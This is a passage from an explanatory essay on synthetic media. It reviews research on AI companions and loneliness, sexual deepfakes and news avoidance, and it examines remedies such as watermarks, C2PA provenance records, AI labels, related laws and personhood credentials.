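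In 2020, Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers combined the experiments on labelling retouched pictures and found that the labels did not protect viewers' body image. Labels might be expected to remove the harm if it came from believing that the bodies were real, so people can apparently feel inadequate even when they know that the body in a picture isn't real.

Viewers might be hurt less by comparing themselves with an influencer they know is synthetic than with a real acquaintance. The Facebook study suggests that students felt worse because they thought their own classmates were having more fun, and an AI influencer's invented holiday is no evidence that a viewer's friends went out without them. But viewers who mistake a synthetic influencer for a real person could get a false idea of how other people live. That would be a small loss of shared reality, similar to a false impression of what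 other citizens think, though nobody appears to have measured it.

### Company that people know is artificial

The essay *Antisocial media* predicts that AI companies will replace people's friends with fake ones who hold their attention and sell them things, and that this will be worse than social media, which at least has real people at the other end. It adds that if everyone else listens to feeds of AI characters, nobody is left to listen to you. The essay offers no data, but researchers have begun to test whether artificial company makes people lonelier.

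The best-known trial is a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, but that advantage shrank among heavy users.

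People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Newspapers often report this as the main finding, but it is the study's weakest evidence of cause, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the small average changes would have happened anyway.

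Shorter experiments have found a benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily conversations, apparently because people felt the chatbot had listened to them.

A larger and longer set of trials had less encouraging results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with each of 3,532 participants. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot best and grew most attached to it, but a month of regular use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. This doesn't necessarily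 contradict the results of De Freitas and colleagues, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely a month later.

Chatbots designed for treatment have done better. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot or went on a waiting list. Those who used it for four weeks improved considerably more. Comparison with a waiting list tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, and an entertainment company selling a virtual girlfriend may not have the same aims or safeguards.

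None of these averages rules out rare but severe harm. Parents have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm, a trial with 981 participants would have about a 9 per cent chance of including any such person. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, though the estimate doesn't measure how many of them the attachment harmed.

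Participants in these trials knew they were talking to software, so whatever harm it did was not a result of deception. But deception does affect how much comfort people get. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, describes nine studies in which 6,282 participants received supportive replies written by AI and were told that either a human or an AI had written them. They found the same replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

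This gives anyone who runs synthetic people a reason to hide what they are. It also suggests that someone who discovers an online friend was invented could lose the comfort the friendship gave them, and perhaps some trust in the next stranger who is kind to them. Victims of romance fraud describe something like this, but measuring it in a trial would require deceiving lonely people for weeks.

Artificial company could still displace human company without deceiving anyone, as Harris and Raskin feared when they predicted competition for intimacy. There is no sign yet from Australia that children who lose social media turn to chatbots instead. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly after the ban for under-16s, but few of them had stopped using social media (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). Despite the limited evidence, the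 New Mexico judge included restrictions on AI chatbots in the safeguards ordered for Meta's young users (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

### Sexual deepfakes

When classmates pass around a fake nude of a girl, she knows it is fake, and often they do too. The picture still humiliates her, and she has to wonder who has seen it and whether it will ever disappear. Proving it is fake may protect her reputation with people who believed it, but it doesn't undo the rest of the harm.

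Surveys give a better measure of how common sexual deepfakes are than of how much they harm victims. In 2025 the child-protection organisation Thorn published a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, of whom about one in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found in 2024 that 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of synthetic sexual images. The two figures aren't comparable, because the surveys covered different ages and countries and used different questions. Some victims in both surveys presumably didn't know that the images existed, so they wouldn't have been counted.

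The best measurements of psychological harm come from research on real intimate images shared without consent. Yanet Ruvalcaba and Asia Eaton reported in 2020 that one in 12 of the 3,044 American adults they surveyed had been victims of this. Women who were victims reported worse psychological wellbeing than other women. A survey can't show how much of that difference the images caused, and no ethical experiment could. In interviews, victims of deepfakes describe similar fear, shame and withdrawal from public life, so it is reasonable to expect comparable harm, but this evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate.

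Fake intimate images are probably the clearest case in which synthetic media has already done something that social media could not do alone. A bully can now make one from a school portrait, without having a real intimate photograph. This harm deserves considerable weight in a comparison of the two technologies, even though it has far fewer victims than Instagram has users. Its effect on shared reality is mostly marginal, and arises when people believe a fake or when women leave public life to avoid becoming the next target.

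### Whether doubt makes people stop caring

In 2018 the technologist Aviv Ovadya suggested that people who constantly come across fakes might give up trying to tell what is true, which he called "reality apathy". Someone in this state would scroll past a genuine video of a mayor taking a bribe because checking it was too much trouble, but wouldn't necessarily believe more falsehoods. Of all the psychological effects people attribute to synthetic media, this one would do the most damage to shared reality, because common standards of evidence are useless if nobody applies them.

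No published experiment appears to have tested the claim directly. The existing studies mostly measure doubt, but someone may doubt a clip because they care very much whether it is real. People may also have sensible reasons not to check. If it takes 20 minutes to verify a clip of a politician in another country, and the answer would change nothing the viewer does, scrolling past is reasonable.

The closest evidence is mixed. In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, readers who learned how hard it was to spot AI pictures visited the newspaper more often over the next few days, whereas apathy would have led them to visit less. But they were paying subscribers to a serious newspaper, so they were unusually likely to care. Wolf and colleagues found that people who had watched AI videos felt less confident in their judgment of later ones and less socially connected. Either feeling could lead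 someone to give up, but the experiment ended too soon to show whether they did.

Many people are tired of the news. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 40 per cent of people across its markets sometimes or often avoided it, up from 29 per cent in 2017. The most common reasons people gave were that the news put them in a bad mood and that there was too much of it. Synthetic media could add to this fatigue but did not start it, since the share avoiding the news had already reached 38 per cent in 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available.

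A proper test would show one group a feed with many convincing fakes for several weeks and another group a similar feed without them. Researchers could then offer both groups a small payment for correctly judging whether a new claim was true, and give them an easy way to check it. If the group that saw fakes checked less often despite the payment, that would be evidence of apathy. If that group checked just as often but believed less of what it saw, the fakes would have made people more suspicious but not apathetic.

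## What could restore trust in genuine material

Companies and governments are trying two technical remedies. One is to mark synthetic files with visible labels or hidden watermarks, so that people and software can recognise them. The other is to attach signed provenance records to genuine files, showing where each file came from and how it was edited. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that detection software checks whether a picture looks fake, while a provenance record shows where it came from. Better image generators don't defeat such a record, because a flawless imitation of a news agency's photograph still lacks the agency's signature.

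### How marking works, and who has to cooperate

A visible label is the simplest mark, but anyone can crop it out. A company can also write "made with AI" into a file's metadata, the descriptive text stored with the picture, but a screenshot doesn't keep it. A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID, for example, makes slight changes to an image that people can't see but matching software can detect.

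Watermarks can work in text too. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two groups each time the model writes a word, and the model favours one of them. If the groups are equally large, 200 words of ordinary writing should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A model that picks favoured words 70 per cent of the time would produce about 140, nearly six standard deviations above chance. If someone rewrites half the passage, the count drops to about 120, which is much weaker evidence.

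All these marks depend on the maker's cooperation. A forger can choose a tool that adds no watermark, or run an open-source model and delete the code that adds one. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. Marks can therefore identify much ordinary AI material, but mostly when the maker isn't trying to hide that it is AI-generated.

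A mark can also discredit genuine material. An ally of the mayor could run the real bribery clip through an AI tool that sharpens the picture and adds a mark, then post the copy as proof that the clip is fake.

### One photograph from camera to reader

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and readers see the records as "Content Credentials". A news photographer might, for example, use a camera that supports the standard to photograph the mayor taking the envelope.

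A camera can calculate a hash of a picture, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs them with a secret key. When a newspaper editor crops and brightens the picture, the editing software lists those changes, calculates a new hash, adds a new signature and keeps the camera's record as an earlier entry. A reader's software can then recalculate the hash, compare it with the signed one, and check that the signature belongs to an organisation on a list of trusted signers.

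A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the events it depicts really happened, because a camera will also sign a staged scene or a photograph of a screen. The signing system can also fail. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its signing certificates after a user showed that one camera's multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture the camera hadn't taken.

The record may also disappear on the way to the reader. The newspaper's website may shrink the picture with software that discards the record, a social platform may delete it when processing the upload, and a reader who takes a screenshot will leave it behind. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their AI files again from four platforms, most of the original marks were gone, although the ones that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had survived. The same processing would presumably remove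 a photographer's record. If a picture passes through five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of preserving the record, the record reaches the reader about a third of the time. A publisher can reduce the loss by keeping a copy of the record online and hiding a watermark in the picture that links to the copy, but this helps only if the platform or reader looks for the watermark.

Readers may also ignore provenance information that reaches them. A photo credit is an old and simple form of this information, and Adena and colleagues tested one in their newsletter experiment. Among people who saw the real photograph, 47.2 per cent thought it was AI-generated when it had no credit, compared with 42.9 per cent when it had the news agency's credit. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

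A missing record is weak evidence of forgery as long as few genuine pictures have one. If 2 per cent of genuine pictures carried a record and no fakes did, a missing record would raise the odds that a picture was fake by only about 2 per cent. If 95 per cent of genuine pictures carried one, a missing record would multiply those odds by 20. The standard would then be much more useful to most readers, but a bystander with an old phone, or a witness who deleted the record to hide from the police, would look like a forger.

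### When only some fakes carry a label

People may take the absence of a label as a sign that something is true. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first studied it with fact-checking labels. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

It is reasonable to trust a clip a little more when it has no label identifying it as fake. If 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, and platforms label a third of the fakes and none of the genuine clips, 93 per cent of the 967 unlabelled clips are genuine, compared with 90 per cent of all the clips. But a viewer who assumes that platforms catch 95 per cent of fakes will think an unlabelled clip is more than 99 per cent likely to be genuine. This mistake is worse with deliberate forgeries, because their makers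 have the strongest reason to avoid marks.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested partial labelling on 1,354 Americans and Europeans. Participants judged whether claims in social media posts were true. Both true and false claims appeared with either AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or wrong. The table compares the unlabelled group with the other two combined, using estimates for a typical person and post calculated from the study's published statistical model.

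| Post | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 86% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% (not significant) |

The labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but led to more mistakes about false claims with human-made images and true claims with AI images. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with d′ falling from 0.47 to 0.41. That fall was barely statistically significant, but the pattern in the table is clearer. People treated "AI-generated" as a judgment about the claim, though it only describes how the picture was made. Labels might still do more good than harm in a feed where most AI images illustrate false claims, such as one full of invented battle scenes.

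### True material with an AI label

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 American and British participants. They found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even if the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. People seemed to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision, so a newspaper that uses AI to shorten a reporter's headline could lose credibility for admitting it.

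Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar penalty in a more representative sample. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. About half of them saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation, so the doubt didn't noticeably spread beyond the article.

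Familiarity with generative AI may reduce this penalty. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, and by about 0.24 points among the rest. Many more people have used a chatbot since then, so the same label might now have less effect.

The experiment by Adena and colleagues suggests that readers' beliefs about whether a picture is AI-generated affect demand for a news outlet more than a label does. Overall demand for the outlet's newsletter stayed between 36.5 and 39.3 per cent, with or without a label or credit. Among people who correctly identified the picture's origin, demand was 9 to 10 percentage points lower for the AI image than for the photograph. Among those who got it wrong, demand was about 10 points higher for the AI image, which they took for a photograph. In both groups, readers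 who thought the picture was AI-generated were less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen a real photograph.

The researchers could not randomly assign what people believed, and readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI images. Still, the result gives publishers an uncomfortable incentive, because an AI picture does them little harm if nobody notices it. Even with an accurate label, only 51.6 per cent of readers said the AI image was AI-generated.

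More detailed disclosure might avoid some of this penalty by distinguishing a brightened photograph from an invented one. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, built a simulated social media feed in which creators could credit their use of AI, mark what they had altered in a picture and explain why. Fifteen viewers each judged nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. On a five-point scale, they rated their comfort with the disclosure on an AI image of a world leader at 3.53, but their trust in the image at 1.73. They were arguably right to judge the two separately, since a creator who is honest about using AI can still show an event that never happened.

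In a separate test, 15 creators each wrote disclosures for three pictures, and the results show that a detailed record can still be wrong. One creator said AI had been used for "audio cleanup" on all three still images. Others described the same edit in different ways, and three attached links to AI conversations about a different picture. With so few participants, the study is more useful for identifying such problems than for measuring how common they are.

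### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks in synthetic output. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it, but people acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which could cover many social media users. Grosereanu (2026), in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI* ("Companies don't have to label every text made with AI"), explains that AI-written text needs a label if its purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest. There are some exceptions, including text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

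These duties began on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the Act, postponing many of the rules for high-risk AI systems but leaving most of the transparency duties on schedule. It gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, starting in December. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying with the transparency duties.

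The AI Act's marking and disclosure duties do not apply to the social platforms where most people see synthetic media. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate. That law lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one way to do so but does not strictly require them.

China makes platforms responsible as well. Its rules, in force since September 2025, require AI companies to add visible labels and hidden metadata. A platform that finds the metadata must tell users that the content is synthetic. If it finds none but the uploader declares the use of AI, it must say that the content may be synthetic. If it has only detected traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected synthetic. These three labels reflect the platform's level of certainty better than a single label would, though users still have to notice the difference.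 An AI company may supply a file without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months.

In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in synthetic images, video and audio and to give users the option of a visible one. From January 2027, large platforms in California must show users any provenance data they find and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option to record it. If companies comply, these later rules would fix several of the points at which the mayor's photograph loses its provenance record.

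New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. By 2025, more than half the states also had laws on election deepfakes, and most of these laws required disclosure. But a federal judge struck down two of California's that year, one on free-speech grounds.

### How much platforms label

Platforms label more AI content than they used to, but *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that 58 per cent of the AI content it identified on TikTok in one round of data collection, and 41 per cent in another, had no label. Creators had added all but one of the labels that did appear.

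Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their AI-generated files in September 2026 and checked a day later whether the platforms had labelled them. Overall, 61 per cent had been labelled. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the files from OpenAI, although those files carried several kinds of mark.

The platforms did worse with deepfakes already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts from searches on subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump. The platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes the researchers identified, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The true labelling rate may be lower, because the researchers looked for visible signs of fakery and would have missed the most convincing deepfakes.

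These figures don't show how many companies broke the law, because the researchers collected them before the grace period for existing AI systems ended, and the platforms had no strict duty to label. AI companies show some signs of preparing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its model Claude.

Stricter labelling would also put AI labels on more genuine material by mistake. In 2024 Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after photographers complained that the old label had appeared on real photographs with minor edits. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when an AI label appears on human-made work. If a real photograph of a mayor taking a bribe is mislabelled, the photographer has few ways to remove the label, and the mayor can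 cite it to dismiss the photograph as fake.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Labels and records for files do nothing about fake accounts, such as the 30 invented neighbours who comment on the mayor's guilt. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" to deal with these accounts. An organisation would check that someone is a real person who doesn't already have its credential, then issue one. When the person joined a website, cryptography would let them prove they held a valid credential without revealing which one. The site would also receive a code that stayed the same for that person on that site but was different on every other site. The site could then refuse them a second account, but two sites couldn't compare codes to track them.

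An operator would need 30 willing people to run 30 accounts. If people rented out their credentials for $20 a month, that would cost $600 a month, which a political campaign could easily afford. A network of 100,000 accounts would cost $2 million a month, so the system would limit very large operations more than small ones. It also couldn't stop a real person from posting whatever a chatbot wrote.

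The greatest risk to privacy comes when the organisation checks who someone is. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to make sure that nobody registers twice. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there, after complaints that it had scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw consent. If iris data is stolen, people can't change their eyes as they would a password. Checking passports avoids the scan but excludes people without documents, and gives a hostile government a way to keep its critics offline.

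Even a well-designed system could discourage people from speaking. A clerk who wants to report the mayor anonymously has to believe that the credential can't identify them, and few people can check the mathematics. A site could discourage fewer people by making the proof optional and showing readers how many of the comments come from verified people.

### Trust in whoever signs

These systems all depend on the public trusting somebody, whether a camera maker, a newspaper or an issuer of credentials. John Wihbey, a media researcher at Northeastern University, argues that this is the main problem. Wihbey (2025), *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, calls a certificate of authenticity "meaningless if citizens distrust the certifier". Wihbey also argues that many people no longer care whether content is authentic. The essay offers little evidence for this,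 and readers of one German newspaper visited it more often after learning how good AI fakes were.

The argument about trust is stronger, because a signature can even increase disagreement. If a clip of the mayor carries only a broadcaster's logo, which any forger could have added, everyone has reason to treat it as weak evidence. A valid signature proves that the clip came from the broadcaster. People who trust the broadcaster to check its footage may then believe the clip, but people who think the broadcaster will show anything have no reason to change their minds.

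Courts have the strongest means of checking a recording, including the power to punish lies. American federal courts already accept some copies of digital files if an expert certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's. But a court may take years to rule, which is too late if the recording could affect an election. People also have to accept the court's findings, and in 2024 only 35 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they had confidence in their courts, down from 59 per cent in 2020.

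Newsrooms work much faster, but trust in them is more divided by party. Far more Democrats than Republicans trust the American mass media, so a newspaper's signature will reassure mostly one side. Platforms reach both sides, but they have a commercial interest in engaging clips and currently delete many of the marks that would help users judge the clips. They could preserve those marks without needing the public's trust, because anyone with the right software could check a preserved signature independently.

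A camera's signature may divide people less than a newspaper's, since few voters have a political opinion about camera makers. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs its photographs, so some bystanders can now produce signed evidence too. For the most disputed recordings, two newsrooms with opposing audiences could examine the original file and sign it separately. If the mayor's supporters and opponents each saw a signature from an outlet they trusted, both groups could accept the clip. The outlet that supports the mayor would have to be willing to tell its readers that the clip is real.
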